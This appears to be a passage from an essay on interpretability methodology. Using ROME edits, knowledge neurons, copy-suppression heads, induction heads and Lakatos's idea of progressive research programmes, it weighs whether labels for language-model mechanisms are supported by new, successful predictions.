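ROME, which rewrites a layer's weights, succeeded on over 96 per cent of the facts that Niu and colleagues tried, but the changes did not carry over to other wordings. After an edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues therefore prefer to say that MLP layers store "token expression patterns".

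These failures are better evidence about the edits than about the neurons. Work by Hase and colleagues suggests that an edit can override a fact without changing how the model stores it, so a narrow edit may leave a broader representation of the fact untouched. The "scattered" result is stronger evidence about the neurons because it comes from suppressing something the model already had. Small effects from suppression are still ambiguous, though, since other neurons may hold the same information.

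Still, the label "knowledge" implies more than the original experiments tested. Someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada can name the city given the country or the country given the city, and can do so when the question is reworded. A label such as "neurons that raise the probability of 'Ottawa' after 'the capital of Canada is'" is clumsy, but it matches the evidence.

### New predictions as the test

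A researcher who wants to keep a label can always explain a contradictory result some other way. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* points out that a failed ablation may mean the label is wrong, the ablation was unsuitable, or the prompts did not engage the mechanism. It also warns against switching measures, for example by promising a result in logit difference and then reporting accuracy because the logit difference fell short.

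Changing the label too readily is just as risky. If a label fits 80 of 100 test sentences, a researcher can make it fit all 100 by adding an exception for each of the other 20. But if the exceptions follow no pattern, the amended label will still fit only about 80 of 100 new sentences.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos faced the same problem with scientific theories. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he treated science as a competition between research programmes, each with a core that its supporters keep and auxiliary hypotheses that they revise. As PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* summarizes his test, a programme progresses if its changes lead to new predictions and some of them turn out to be right.

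Astronomy has two well-known examples. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted position. Astronomers later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet they called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

Copy suppression does well on this test. McDougall and colleagues repeated their analysis of the QK weights on GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. The two heads that stood out were among the three that write most strongly against the right answer on IOI. Two heads chosen at random would both fall in that group about once in 25,000 tries. The old label gave no reason to expect this, or to expect the negative heads to attend less to "Mary" once the name movers stop copying it. The fitted numbers that raised the stricter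 score from 25 to 61 per cent are closer to Vulcan so far, because they have led to no new finding. The old label still works for the IOI task alone, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* still lists both negative heads under it in 2026.

For induction heads, the result is mixed. The broad hypothesis led to a risky prediction about large models, which failed for few-shot learning. The narrower claim is about predicting later tokens, a measure Olsson and colleagues had already chosen in 2022, before the contrary evidence, so falling back on it does not mean switching measures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) has since tested this claim by ablating 9 per cent of heads in a model that gained layers during training and in one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. Ablating function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than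 ablating induction heads did. For token prediction, the harm from ablating induction heads grew along the text until it exceeded the harm from ablating function-vector heads. The paper reports this crossover for the two modified models but not for the ordinary one, so the narrower claim may depend on the architecture. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* calls induction heads the strongest candidate for a claim that several independent methods support, but it is referring only to the claim about copying, and it notes that a new quantitative prediction is still untested.

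The label "knowledge neuron" does worst, because it suggests that changing a fact in one wording should change it in others, and the edits mostly failed to do so. "Token expression patterns" fits those failures, but Niu and colleagues introduced the term to describe them, so the failures can't also count as successful predictions. The new label can be tested further. If the plural neuron tracks which words occur together, suppressing it should lower the probability of a new adjective in proportion to how often that adjective precedes plural nouns in the training text. An adjective that is common before plurals but unaffected by suppressing the neuron would count against the label.
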